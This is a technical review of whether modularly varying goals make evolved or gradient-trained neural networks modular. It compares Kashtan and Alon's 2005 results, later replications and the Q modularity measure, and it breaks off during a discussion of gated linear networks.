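# Do modularly varying goals make neural networks modular? Tests of Kashtan and Alon's 2005 result

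## What Kashtan and Alon did in 2005, and why it became an open question for trained networks

A neural network is modular when its units form groups, called modules, whose members interact strongly with each other and weakly with the rest of the network. Networks produced by simulated evolution usually solve their task without forming modules. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon of the Weizmann Institute of Science reported in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* that one change to the search was enough to produce modules. They repeatedly switched the task between goals that combined the same subtasks in different ways, and called this modularly varying goals (MVG). This report examines whether the effect is robust and whether it also appears in neural networks trained by modern methods.

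The answer matters to people who want to understand networks, because they could inspect a modular network one part at a time. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers reverse-engineer a trained network by splitting it into parts, guessing what each part does, and testing the guesses. The splitting is already difficult, because single neurons, the obvious candidates for parts, often respond to several unrelated things, and whole layers seem too coarse. A training regime that produced networks with natural divisions would remove much of that difficulty.

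The idea started in biology and reached AI safety through John Wentworth's 2019 blog post *Evolution of Modularity*, which summarized a chapter from Alon's textbook on systems biology. In Wentworth's reading, an evolved system comes to mirror the structure of its environment. Bacteria must chase or avoid different chemicals in different places, and they have separate components for sensing, processing and movement. The ribosome, the cell's machine for building proteins, faces nearly the same demands everywhere, and most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own. Wentworth offered these examples as qualitative support and said he had seen no quantitative evidence that modularly varying goals explain modules in nature.

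Callum McDougall, Avery Griffin and Lucius Bushnaq took up the idea in 2022 at the AI Safety Camp, a research programme, with Wentworth as their mentor. They wanted to know which conditions select for modules, and hoped that one day an AI system's goals might sit in a distinct part that people could find and change. They first tried to repeat the 2005 neural-network experiment, and mostly failed. That June they published a list of ten experiments for others to run. The first was to test MVG in modern trained networks, for instance on pairs of handwritten digits. Another was to repeat Kashtan and Alon's other experiment, on logic circuits, which the team had skipped.

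In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) still cite the 2005 result as showing that modularly varying goals (MVG) can promote modular networks, but they say it is poorly understood how learning organizes shared computation into specialized parts. Three questions are easily confused in this literature: whether MVG produces modules in evolved networks, whether it does so in networks trained by gradient descent, and whether the usual modularity score detects modules at all.

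### Two senses of modularity

Structural modularity is modularity in the pattern of connections or weights. Functional modularity is modularity in what the parts compute. For example, one part might handle only the left half of an image, and damaging it would leave the handling of the right half intact. Neither kind of modularity implies the other.

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built networks from two modules of 25 neurons each, gave each module a separate digit as input, and varied the number of connections between them. The modules specialized only weakly even when the structural modularity score passed 0.4, out of a maximum of 0.5 for two equal modules. Specialization rose sharply only close to that maximum.

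Conversely, a network can have functional modules that no grouping of its neurons would reveal. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks on eleven cognitive tasks and looked for parts whose removal would harm one task and spare another. In networks of tanh neurons, a common type, no division of the neurons separated the two tasks they compared (the separation score was 0.00). The score rose to 0.47 when they allowed a part to be a set of directions in the network's activity, with each direction mixing many neurons.

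### The score: Q and Qm

Kashtan and Alon measured structural modularity. Their starting point was Q, which Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, had introduced in 2003 for networks of every kind, including friendships and scientific collaborations. Q is the share of connections that fall inside modules, minus the share expected by chance. For a network with $L$ connections divided into $K$ modules,

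$$Q=\sum_{s=1}^{K}\left[\frac{l_s}{L}-\left(\frac{d_s}{2L}\right)^2\right]$$

where $l_s$ is the number of connections inside module $s$, and $d_s$ is the sum of the degrees of its nodes (a node's degree is the number of connections it has). The squared term is the chance level. A network with $L$ connections has $2L$ connection ends, and a fraction $d_s/2L$ of them belong to module $s$. If the ends paired up at random, both ends of a connection would land in module $s$ with a probability of about that fraction squared.

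Take two triangles joined by a single edge. There are 7 edges, 3 of them inside each triangle. Within a triangle two nodes have degree 2 and the one at the bridge has degree 3, so the degree sum is 7. Treating each triangle as a module gives

$$Q=2\times\left(\frac{3}{7}-\left(\frac{7}{14}\right)^2\right)=2\times\left(\frac{3}{7}-\frac{1}{4}\right)\approx 0.36.$$

A worse division has a lower Q. Moving one of the bridge nodes into the other triangle's module reduces Q to about 0.12. Putting all six nodes into one module makes Q exactly 0, because every connection is inside that module, as would be expected by chance. Scoring a network means searching for the division with the highest Q.

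The raw number is hard to interpret on its own. Newman and Girvan found that networks with clear communities typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. But as *Quality functions in community detection* (2007) points out, the best attainable Q usually grows with the size of the network, and random networks can reach high values through fluctuations alone. Kashtan and Alon therefore rescaled it:

$$Q_m=\frac{Q-Q_{\text{rand}}}{Q_{\text{max}}-Q_{\text{rand}}}$$

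Here $Q_{\text{rand}}$ is the average Q of randomly rewired networks and $Q_{\text{max}}$ is the highest Q that a network with the same degrees could reach. A Qm of 0 means the network is as modular as the average rewired one, and a Qm of 1 means it is as modular as its degrees allow. The two triangles have a Q of only 0.36, but their Qm is 1 because no other way of wiring six nodes with those degrees, with at most one edge between any two nodes, gives a higher Q.

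Both scores treat a connection as either present or absent. That suits small evolved networks with few connections. In a typical trained network, nearly every possible connection has a nonzero weight, so a researcher must first choose a rule for turning weights into a graph. Different rules can lead to different conclusions about whether the same network is modular.

### The logic circuits

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate networks, scores each on the task, discards the worse ones, and refills the population with mutated and recombined copies of the better ones. Each round is called a generation. A candidate's survival depends only on its performance and any penalty the experimenter adds; the procedure does not otherwise examine the network's internal structure.

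Kashtan and Alon first evolved circuits of NAND gates, simple components that output 0 only when both of their inputs are 1. Each circuit received four binary inputs, X, Y, Z and W. In the fixed-goal condition it had to compute

(X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W),

where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. In the MVG condition the goal alternated every 20 generations between this formula and

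(X XOR Y) OR (Z XOR W).

The two goals share both XOR subtasks and differ only in whether they combine the results with AND or OR. AND and OR disagree when exactly one of the XORs is true, which happens for 8 of the 16 possible inputs. A circuit that is perfect on one goal therefore gets half the answers wrong immediately after the goal switches.

Circuits evolved under the fixed goal had an average Qm of 0.12, barely above random wiring, while those evolved under MVG averaged 0.54. The MVG circuits typically had one part for each XOR and a small final part that combined them, so switching goals required changing only the final part.

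Switching goals also made the search faster, even though the target kept moving. Under the fixed goal, 36 of 50 runs reached a perfect solution, and they took about 9,000 generations. Under MVG, all 50 did, in about 1,400 generations, or roughly 70 switches. Kashtan and Alon proposed that repeated switching steers the population towards a region of the space of possible networks where good solutions to both goals lie close together, and that the modular networks seem to be in this region. The measurements fit that explanation, but they do not show that only modular networks are found there. A non-modular network might also happen to be one mutation away from a solution to the other goal.

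Two controls narrow down what caused the modules. When Kashtan and Alon switched between goals that had no subtasks in common, modules did not appear, so changing the goal is not enough to produce them. When they evolved already modular circuits further under a fixed goal, with pressure to stay small, the circuits lost their modularity within tens of generations.

The speed of that loss suggests that smaller, less modular solutions were easy to reach, and that populations evolved toward them as soon as nothing rewarded the ability to switch goals. On this evidence, modularity from MVG lasts only while the goals keep switching. Anyone who trains a network under MVG and then finishes with a long stretch on a single goal could erase the effect before measuring it.

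### The retina task

The second experiment, which later researchers have mostly tried to repeat, used neural networks. The input is a "retina" of eight pixels, four wide and two high. The left and right halves have four pixels each, and a half contains an object when its pixels form one of the patterns defined for that side. The network's task is to detect either whether both sides contain an object (left AND right) or whether at least one does (left OR right). The fixed-goal condition used one of these tasks throughout, and the MVG condition switched between them.

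The networks had four layers, and signals ran only forward. The search used several separate populations, with a population size of 600, and every 10 generations it copied the 50 best networks from each population into the others.

The average Qm was 0.15 under the fixed goal and 0.35 under MVG. This difference of 0.20 is about half the difference of 0.42 found for the circuits, so the evidence for neural networks was weaker from the start. How the modules in the MVG networks functioned is perhaps more persuasive than the score. Each side of the retina typically had its own module, and a network often adapted to a new goal by changing the threshold of a single neuron.

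One threshold can do this because a neuron in these networks fires if the sum of its weighted inputs reaches its threshold. Suppose the output neuron receives a 1 from the left module when there is a left object and a 1 from the right module when there is a right object, both with weight 1. With a threshold of 2 it fires only if both objects are present (AND), and with a threshold of 1 it fires if either is (OR). A mutation that switches the threshold between 1 and 2 therefore turns a perfect network for one goal into a perfect network for the other. This is evidence of functional modularity that Qm alone could not have provided.

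### What the set-up built in

Several features of the experiments were unrelated to switching goals, and later tests changed many of them. Each neuron could have at most three incoming connections, and the output neuron at most two. Weights were integers. Circuits and networks were penalized for gates or neurons beyond a set number.

These restrictions favour sparse networks, which can be modular even without changing goals. A penalty on connections is the main rival explanation for modules. But the fixed-goal networks evolved under the same restrictions and scored far lower on modularity, so the restrictions alone cannot explain the 2005 result, and the comparison isolates the effect of switching goals.

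It isolates that effect only under these restrictions, and MVG may depend on them. With three incoming connections, no neuron in the first layer can receive input from all four pixels of one side, so the network has to evaluate each side in stages. The output neuron can take in only two signals, which favors a design with one signal per side. Integer weights rule out many solutions that need finely tuned weights, and the penalty on size leaves little room for spare neurons. If a later experiment lifts the caps on connections, more non-modular networks can handle both goals, and some of them may adapt to a switch as fast as the modular ones. Failing to find modules in such a network would be evidence against MVG as a general law, but much weaker evidence that the original experiment was unsound.

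Modern training differs from the 2005 experiments in more than the restrictions. Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which starts from a single network and adjusts all its weights together, in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error. It cannot train the 2005 networks unmodified because their neurons either fire or do not, so a slight change in a weight usually leaves the output unchanged and gives no slope to follow. Gradient descent on one network also lacks the competition of an evolving population, in which lineages that recover quickly after each switch leave more descendants. That competition is how MVG is supposed to favor modular designs, so if switching goals produces modules under gradient descent, it must do so in some other way.

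*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that gradient descent tends not to find modular solutions even when the task is modular. This is consistent with Kashtan and Alon's result, because their fixed-goal networks also had a modular task that never changed and did not become modular.

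## Attempts to repeat the result with simulated evolution

The AI Safety Camp team tried to repeat only the neural-network half of the 2005 work, because the retina task was simpler to program than the logic circuits. The team evolved networks of fewer than twenty neurons, which were non-modular under both the fixed AND goal and MVG. The team then varied the mutation rate, the population size and the method of choosing parents, but still found no modules.

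It is hard to know how much weight to give this result. The team published no table of modularity scores, so readers cannot tell whether the MVG networks were slightly more modular than the fixed-goal ones. In the 2005 paper, the average Qm of neural networks differed by only 0.20 between the two conditions, which could be difficult to spot by looking at individual networks. The team also did not report how quickly its networks recovered after each switch, and MVG had little chance to work if they never recovered before the next one.

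The team also used a simpler selection scheme than Kashtan and Alon. They argued that such details should not matter if MVG is as general a cause of modularity as the 2005 paper suggested, but the effect could be real and still depend on them.

The team was working on a more exact replication and hoped to return to the circuits. It also reported that Kashtan still had the original code and was willing to share it. Nobody appears to have published a result from that code since.

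### Charging networks for their connections

Nine years before the failed replication, another group used almost the same task to test the main rival explanation, connection costs. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013), Clune, Mouret and Lipson evolved populations of 1,000 networks on the unchanging AND task for 25,000 generations, with 50 runs per condition. One condition selected networks for performance alone. The other also selected for low connection cost, which by default was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. Performance still mattered more, because the cost affected selection only 25% of the time.

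The median Q was 0.18 without the connection cost and 0.42 with it. To see whether the modules matched the task, Clune and colleagues divided each network into two parts, using the split that gave the highest Q. The left and right inputs fell into separate modules in 56% of the runs with the cost and in none of the runs without it. In 39% of the runs with the cost and none of the runs without it, the network contained one neuron that detected left objects perfectly and another that did the same for right objects.

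These scores are raw Q, not the rescaled Qm used in 2005, so a Q of 0.42 does not mean that the 2013 networks were more modular than the 2005 networks with a Qm of 0.35.

A cost based on length could have given away part of the answer. The eight inputs sit in a row, so the four left pixels are close together and cheap to connect to the same neurons. Clune and colleagues checked this in two ways:

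- When they charged for the number of connections and ignored length, Q was 0.36 and the inputs separated in 52% of runs. Only 10% of runs had the pair of perfect detectors, down from 39%.
- When they kept the length cost but shuffled the positions of the inputs, Q was 0.35, still well above the level without a cost.

So the modules do not depend on the layout, although charging for length seems to help produce clean detectors.

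In another control, Clune and colleagues had the networks report whether any four pixels were on, a task with no natural division. The connection cost raised Q there too, though not as far as on the retina task. A higher Q under a connection cost is therefore not enough to show that a network has split its task into subtasks. The counts of separated inputs and perfect detectors are better evidence of that.

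Selection for performance alone did not find the modular networks because it does not favor one perfect solution over another, and non-modular solutions are far more numerous, as *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* points out. Clune and colleagues searched for the best network at each combination of modularity and connection cost, and found perfect solutions almost everywhere, including many that were non-modular and had high connection costs. Among the high-performing networks with the lowest connection costs, however, nearly all were modular. Making mutations delete connections more often did not have the same effect as selecting for low connection cost, even when deletions were ten times as likely as additions.

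### Modularly varying goals in the 2013 experiment

Clune and colleagues also evolved networks under MVG with no connection cost, and varied the number of generations between switches. At the most effective switching rate, MVG alone produced networks about as modular as those evolved on a fixed goal with a connection cost. When the goal changed too slowly, MVG networks were significantly less modular than those fixed-goal networks. Combining MVG with a connection cost produced the most modular networks.

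This is the closest thing to an independent replication of the 2005 neural-network result. A different group used a different selection algorithm and separated the effect of MVG from that of connection costs. The 2022 team relied on the same paper to explain its own failure, but discussed only the connection-cost result and a test with a single change of goal. Its literature review mentioned that adding MVG to a connection cost increased modularity, but not that MVG had worked alone.

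Clune and colleagues made this comparison in terms of Q, and the figures for separated inputs and perfect detectors come from networks evolved on a fixed goal. The 2013 result therefore supports the claim that MVG produces structural modularity, but provides less evidence about whether the modules handled the left and right sides.

The weak effect of slow switching fits the 2005 finding that modular circuits became tangled within tens of generations once their goal stopped changing, since long gaps between switches give a population time to lose its modules. Switching too fast could cause a different problem. Half of the possible patterns on each side count as objects, so a network that ignores the right side and reports only left objects is correct on 75% of inputs under both goals. A network that is perfect on one goal drops to 50% right after a switch. If the goal changes again before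 better networks can spread, selection may favour the network that ignores the right side. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* likewise describes MVG as effective only at certain frequencies of change.

### Which differences could explain the disagreement

The table compares the three experiments under MVG, without an added connection cost.

| | Kashtan and Alon, 2005 | Clune and colleagues, 2013 | AI Safety Camp, 2022 |
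|---|---|---|---|
| Connections into a neuron | At most 3, and 2 for the output | No cap, but at most 2 neurons feed the output | Not stated |
| Limit on size | Penalty for neurons beyond a set number | At most 8, 4 and 2 neurons in the hidden layers | Fewer than 20 neurons |
| Weights | Integers | −2, −1, 1 or 2 | Not stated |
| Selection | Several populations that exchange their best networks | One population, with pairwise contests to choose parents | Simpler than in 2005, with several variants |
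| Time between switches | 20 generations for the circuits | Varied | Not stated |
| Result | Qm of 0.35, against 0.15 for a fixed goal | At best, similar to the Q of 0.42 from a connection cost | Non-modular, like the fixed-goal networks |

The 2013 experiment makes some explanations of the 2022 failure less likely. MVG worked in that experiment without a cap on incoming connections, a penalty for extra neurons, or several populations exchanging networks. The simpler selection scheme therefore probably did not cause the failure, especially since the 2022 team tried more than one scheme.

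Both positive experiments limited the output to two signals. The 2005 experiment capped the output's connections, and the 2013 experiment had at most two neurons in the last hidden layer. If the 2022 networks had more neurons feeding the output, they could have mixed left and right information all the way to the output. An experiment that varied only the width of the last hidden layer would test directly whether this limit matters.

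The switching rate is an even more obvious possible explanation, because Clune and colleagues showed that it matters. The 2022 team listed mutation rates, selection strategies and population sizes among the settings it varied, but not the time between switches.

The kind of mutation could matter too. *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues, 2013) reports simulations in which mutations that added random numbers to interaction strengths led to modules only in special situations. One plausible reason is that adding a random number almost never makes a weight exactly zero, so unneeded connections remain. The 2013 algorithm could delete a connection outright. Changing the mutation rate, as the 2022 team did, would not make up for a rule that rarely removes connections.

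Experiments on other kinds of evolved network also suggest that the effect depends on the set-up. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* cites several cases in which modularly varying goals (MVG) failed to produce modules in different types of network. Bongard (2015) describes a related failure with HyperNEAT, which produced modules only on the simplest problems. HyperNEAT evolves a compact set of rules for generating a network instead of evolving each connection separately.

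Simulated gene networks, in which genes switch one another on and off, give mixed results. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, the target pattern of gene activity kept alternating, and modularity did not increase under any combination of parameters. Modularity also did not increase in a version where only half of the genes took part in the changing contest, which suggests that the first result was not simply due to the whole target changing each time and leaving no shared part to preserve.

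By contrast, *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* reports that networks became more modular when they had to produce a second activity pattern as well as the first. The increase was larger in networks with fewer connections. The result does not replicate MVG, because MVG rewards only one goal at a time, but it does support the suspicion that limits on connections make modules easier to evolve.

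Later work with the retina task has not settled whether changing goals produce modules. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (Ellefsen, Huizinga and Torresen, 2019) reused the 2013 network design but kept the AND goal fixed, so it did not test this. It directly rewarded particular network structures, for example by favouring networks with a high Q or a population whose members divided the task in different ways. Such rewards can help evolution find better solutions.

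### Why repeating a switch might favour tangled networks

The 2022 team began with a simple argument for why modularly varying goals (MVG) should favor modular networks. When the goal changes, a typical non-modular network may need changes to almost all of its weights, while a modular network needs changes in only one module. If that module contains a tenth of the parameters, the search has a tenth as many dimensions, so the modular network should adapt faster and leave more descendants.

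In the 2013 networks, as in those from 2005, a network with one perfect detector for each side could turn AND into OR by moving the output neuron's threshold a single step. Each copy of the network had about a 1 in 48 chance of making that change, so about 20 of 1,000 copies would solve the new task in the first generation.

Clune and colleagues tested adaptation by taking networks that were perfect on one goal and switching them once to the other. Networks evolved with a connection cost adapted much faster:

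| Change of goal | With a connection cost | Without a connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| AND to OR | 3 generations | 65 generations |
| OR to AND | 12 generations | 222.5 generations |

These medians fit the fewer-parameters argument, but modularity may not fully explain them. The networks evolved with a cost also had fewer neurons and connections, which left less to adjust, and the cost still applied after the switch.

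The 2022 team then noticed a gap in its argument. A modular network may adapt faster than a typical tangled one, but some tangled networks will happen to be a single mutation away from solving the other goal. If the same two goals alternate over and over, selection can find and keep those networks, which might handle that particular switch as well as a modular network or better. Selection cannot do this when there is only a single, unexpected switch, which would explain why the modular networks did so well in the 2013 test.

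The team proposed randomly sampled MVG (RMVG) as a remedy. Instead of alternating between two goals, the experimenter draws goals from a large set that all use the same subtasks, and never repeats a goal. A network therefore cannot adapt to switching between two familiar goals. Only its solutions to the shared subtasks remain useful from one goal to the next, so selection should favour networks that can recombine those solutions easily. The team acknowledged that the goals might change too often for the search to find good solutions.

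This explanation does not easily account for the positive results, because the 2005 and 2013 experiments also switched repeatedly between the same two goals and still produced modular networks. Repetition alone is therefore not enough to favour tangled networks. If the explanation is right, something else about the 2022 set-up must have made tuned, tangled networks easier to reach, such as more neurons feeding the output or weights that could take finer values. The team also considered the simpler possibility that its search could not find the modular solutions.

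Recovery times could help tell these possibilities apart. A non-modular network tuned to the AND–OR switch should recover quickly from that switch but slowly from a new goal, such as "left but not right", while a modular network should recover quickly from both. If the 2022 networks recovered slowly even from the familiar switch, the tuning explanation would be wrong, and the search would more likely be the problem.

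RMVG would be difficult to test on the original retina because only ten goals are usable. Each side gives a yes-or-no answer, and there are 16 ways to combine two such answers into one, but six of them ignore at least one side. A retina with four parts would allow 65,536 combinations, including some that ignore a part. Another option is to use subtasks with more than two possible answers, such as recognizing digits, and combine the answers with arithmetic.

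## Changing the goal while training by gradient descent

The AI Safety Camp team proposed a test for modern networks that uses handwritten digits. A convolutional network, which scans images with small filters, sees two digits, M1 and M2, and must output a×M1 + b×M2. The experimenter changes a and b every few epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The network never receives a and b as inputs, so they affect it only through its errors. A control network trains with a and b fixed. Since a and b can be any real numbers, goals need not repeat, which makes this a form of randomly sampled MVG (RMVG). The team hoped that the network would learn to recognize each digit separately and combine the results only at the end.

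### What the changing goal can select for

Suppose the last hidden layer has two units, and the output is a weighted sum of them plus a constant. The units might hold M1 and M2, in which case the output weights are simply a and b. But they might equally hold M1+M2 and M1−M2, because

$$aM_1+bM_2=\frac{a+b}{2}(M_1+M_2)+\frac{a-b}{2}(M_1-M_2).$$

For the goal 3×M1 + M2, the separated network needs output weights of 3 and 1, and the mixed network needs 2 and 1. Whenever the goal changes, either network can adapt by changing its output weights alone. (Many kinds of unit cannot go below zero, but such a unit can hold M1−M2+9, and the constant in the output can cancel the 9.)

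The changing goal does rule out a layer that keeps only the sum. Under the fixed goal M1 + M2, both units could hold the sum. A 3 and a 5 would then give the same values as two 4s, so no output weights could compute 3×M1 + M2 from that layer.

Two goals are enough to rule this out, as long as neither is a multiple of the other. If the same layer can serve both goals with only the output weights changed, then M1 and M2 can each be calculated from it, and so can every other goal of this form. Drawing hundreds of goals therefore constrains this layer no more than alternating between two does. RMVG was meant to stop a network from adapting to one familiar switch, but here a mixed network that can make one switch by changing only its output weights can make every other switch the same way.

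The mixed network also need not adapt more slowly. Apart from scale and a flipped sign, M1+M2 and M1−M2 are M1 and M2 measured along axes rotated by 45 degrees, and plain gradient descent on the output weights is equally fast along either set of axes. Adam, a popular variant that sets each weight's step size separately, lacks this symmetry, so the choice of training method could affect which network adapts faster.

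By this reasoning, the changing goal forces the network to keep both digits but not to separate them in the last hidden layer. Saha and colleagues found that whether tasks line up with single neurons can depend on the type of neuron. Dividing up the neurons failed to separate the tasks in their tanh networks but scored 0.59 for separation in networks of softplus neurons, whose output is never negative.

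The argument does not settle what happens in earlier layers. Recognizing a digit takes several nonlinear steps, and it may be easier to finish them for each image before combining the results. But that would favor separation under the fixed goal too, since M1+M2 is already a sum of one term per image. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) offers some support for separation without switching. Its network learned to add two separate pairs of numbers, and a search for the weights used for each sum suggested that the two sets were independent. However, the network had a separate output for each sum, which makes separation easier than in the digit task.

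### A small trial with digits

A reader of the team's list tried the proposal and described the result in the comments. The network's input was one image with both digits side by side, and its last hidden layer had two units. In the fixed condition, it learned M1+M2 for 100 epochs. In the varying condition, a and b were random nonzero integers from −8 to 8 that changed every 10 epochs, except in the last 10 epochs, when both were 1.

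To measure modularity, the commenter replaced one digit, kept the other, and calculated how much the network's activations changed relative to their size. If each digit had its own part of the network, replacing one would leave many activations unchanged.

The average was 0.68 under the fixed goal and 0.55 under varying goals, over about four runs each. The values varied between runs by about 0.02 and 0.05 respectively, so the difference is probably real. In one or two further runs with varying goals, the network learned nothing.

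A lower score does not necessarily mean that the network has modules, and the commenter was not satisfied with the measure. Any part of the activations that stays constant when the digits change adds to their size but not to the movement. If a network scores 0.68, adding a constant part at right angles to the rest and 0.73 times as long lowers the score to 0.55 without making anything more separate. Varying goals could plausibly have changed the constant part, because the targets ranged from −144 to 144 instead of from 0 to 18.

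In the two-unit layer, the measure also cannot distinguish units that hold M1 and M2 from units that hold M1+M2 and M1−M2, because rotating the axes leaves every length and distance unchanged. Recording each unit separately would work better, because a unit's value would change with only one digit if it held M1, but with both if it held M1+M2.

### Switching between image categories

*Enhancing network modularity to mitigate catastrophic forgetting* (Chen and Murata, 2020) reports a larger test on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten categories. One convolutional network learned to detect airplanes. Another alternated every epoch between detecting airplanes and detecting trucks. Each switch changed only the correct answers, not the photographs.

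At the end of training, Q (the share of connections inside modules minus the share expected by chance) was 0.204 with switching and 0.187 with the fixed goal. Ten untrained networks averaged 0.142. Switching also gave a higher Q when the fixed goal was "bird or not" (0.220 against 0.186) and on CIFAR-100, a related dataset (0.219 against 0.198). Q tended to rise as the number of goals increased from two to eight.

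But the two networks differed in more than their goals. Chen and Murata multiplied every filter weight in the switching network by 0.99 each epoch, so a weight would shrink by 99.8% over 600 epochs unless training built it back up. This shrinkage resembles the connection costs that produced modules in evolved networks without any change of goal. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was also higher for the switching network, because training on the fixed goal became unstable at the higher rate.

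Other results in the same paper show how much these choices matter:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Learning rate | Q |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.142 |
| Fixed goal | 0.07 | 0.187 |
| Fixed goal, all filter weights shrink | Not stated | 0.200 |
| Airplane and truck alternate, all filter weights shrink | 0.1 | 0.204 |
| Fixed goal | 0.01 | 0.234 |
| Fixed goal, all filter weights shrink | 0.01 | 0.269 |
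| Fixed goal, only weights between modules shrink | 0.01 | 0.551 |

Shrinkage without switching accounts for almost three quarters of the original difference. The remaining difference is about 0.005 and comes from one network per condition. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 raised Q under a fixed goal by 0.047, which is more than twice the original difference and gives the fixed-goal network a higher Q than the switching one. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence that switching itself raised Q.

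The switching network did learn new categories, cats and ships, faster than the fixed-goal network, and shrinkage alone did not produce the same speed. Modularity may not be the reason, because the network in the last row of the table had a far higher Q but learned new categories more slowly than the switching network. Practice on two categories might instead have produced more widely useful image features. Chen and Murata also trained a network on trucks for 100 epochs and then on airplanes for 600, and it learned cats no faster than one trained only on airplanes, but by then it may have lost most of what it had learned about trucks.

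Even without these confounds, the experiment would not be a close test of MVG, because "airplane or not" and "truck or not" are not different combinations of the same subtasks. In a related conference paper, *Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting by Varying Goals*, Chen and Murata acknowledge that such goals share no clear subproblems and give their method a different name for that reason. The goals may still share low-level features such as edges and curves. In the 2005 experiments, switching between goals that shared no subtasks did not produce modules.

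The conference paper counted small wiring patterns among four nodes instead of reporting Q, and found that two densely connected patterns were especially common after switching. A network can contain many such patterns without dividing into modules. The learning rate again differed, at 0.1 with switching and 0.01 without.

Experiments that train several goals together also suggest that penalties on weights matter. Shi and colleagues trained networks on five arithmetic rules at once, such as a+b and a×b, with separate outputs for each rule. The inputs were pairs of handwritten digits in one version and binary numbers in another. The networks developed parts that served particular rules when training included a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero. Having several related goals was not enough without the penalty. In the binary version, a score for how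 far weights in the deepest hidden layer specialized in one rule was 0.28 without the penalty and 0.88 with a strong one.

### Why measures disagree about trained networks

Calculating Q for a trained network requires a rule for turning its weights into a graph. Chen and Murata treated each channel (the set of values that one filter produces across the image) as a node, and based the strength of the link between two channels on the variance of the weights in the filter connecting them. A filter whose nine weights are all 0.5 has zero variance, so their graph would contain no link between those channels, even though the filter passes on a strong signal. The 2022 team suggested using the size of the weights instead, which would make the same link strong.

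The scale of the weights is also partly arbitrary. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise. Multiplying such a neuron's incoming weights and constant term by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's behavior unchanged, but it changes the graph and can therefore change Q.

When two digits sit side by side, a graph of channels would also not contain separate left and right modules, even if the network never mixed information from the two digits. The same filters scan both halves of the image, so the same channels process both digits.

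The 2022 team measured modularity in two ways, one using the size of the weights and the other using derivatives, which describe how strongly one neuron affects another. They found that one measure could show statistically significant modularity in a network while the other showed none.

The team also passed on a remark by Daniel Filan, whose group had reported that trained networks were surprisingly modular. The group reportedly repeated its experiments with a different measure and found no more modularity than chance would produce. This account is second-hand, and Filan (2024) still reports the positive result in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*. He used a method that divides a network into groups with strong internal and weak external connections. Trained networks were typically easier to divide than untrained ones, and often easier than random networks with the same distribution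 of weights. Both reports can be true, since they concern different measures. Filan also found that many, but not all, of the groups mattered to the network's performance or responded to consistent features of the input.

A network can be easier to divide than a random one and still be far from cleanly separated. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found that the clusters in pre-trained models were highly entangled. They then trained models with a penalty on interaction between clusters, which made the clusters more separate but not more specialized in particular tasks.

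Researchers can avoid turning weights into a graph by comparing the activity of units instead. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, trained more than 300 networks to recognize handwritten digits and compared eight measures of how similar two units are. Four measures compare how the units respond to inputs, and the other four compare how the units affect the output. Lange and colleagues then grouped similar units by maximizing Q. The input-based measures generally grouped the units differently from the output-based ones.

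They also found that dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, raised Q more than penalties on the weights did, although they had expected it to lower Q. Dropout made units behave almost identically, and groups of such units score well on Q without dividing the task into parts. Chen and Murata used dropout in all their networks, so it cannot explain the differences between their conditions, but it may have affected all their scores.

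Neither kind of comparison would reliably show whether the network represents the two digits separately. A last hidden layer could have two units that hold M1+M2 and two that hold M1−M2. The sum and difference of two independent digits with equal variance are uncorrelated, so a measure based on correlations would divide the units into two modules, just as it would if one pair held M1 and the other M2. The network has only one output, so a measure that compares the units' effects on it, adjusted for the strength of the effect, would not divide them in either case.

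When modularity is measured can also matter. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) reports that functional modularity in recurrent networks rose within the first 300 training steps, while structural modularity rose more slowly. These results come from the half of the runs in which clear differentiation appeared. If the same holds under changing goals, measuring only the weights could miss modules that have already formed in the network's activity.

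### Alternating tasks with fast gates

Some recent research on learning tasks in sequence builds modules into the network and asks when they help, as *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (2026) does. Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, asked instead how specialized parts can arise while tasks alternate. In the simplest case, their network had two weight matrices, $W_1$ and $W_2$, and two adjustable numbers called gates, $c_1$ and $c_2$:

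$$y=c_1W_1x+c_2W_2x.$$

Gradient descent adjusted both the matrices and the gates. Training alternated between two tasks in blocks, and the network received no signal indicating the current task. Each task was a random linear transformation of the input, chosen so that the two tasks' correct outputs were at right angles.

When the gates learned at the same speed as the weights and had no constraints, both matrices changed to fit the current task and lost the previous one. Each matrix instead came to hold one task when the gates learned faster than the weights and penalties kept the gates from going negative or growing too large. After a task switch, the network then mostly changed its gates.

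This happens because the update to each matrix is proportional to its gate, so a matrix whose gate is nearly closed hardly changes and keeps what it has learned. Specialized matrices in turn make the gates respond faster to the errors that follow a switch. Sandbrink and colleagues derived how much specialization is lost along the way:

$$\bar w=\sqrt{1-\frac{1}{2}\frac{\tau_c}{\tau_w}\left(1-\bar c^2\right)}$$

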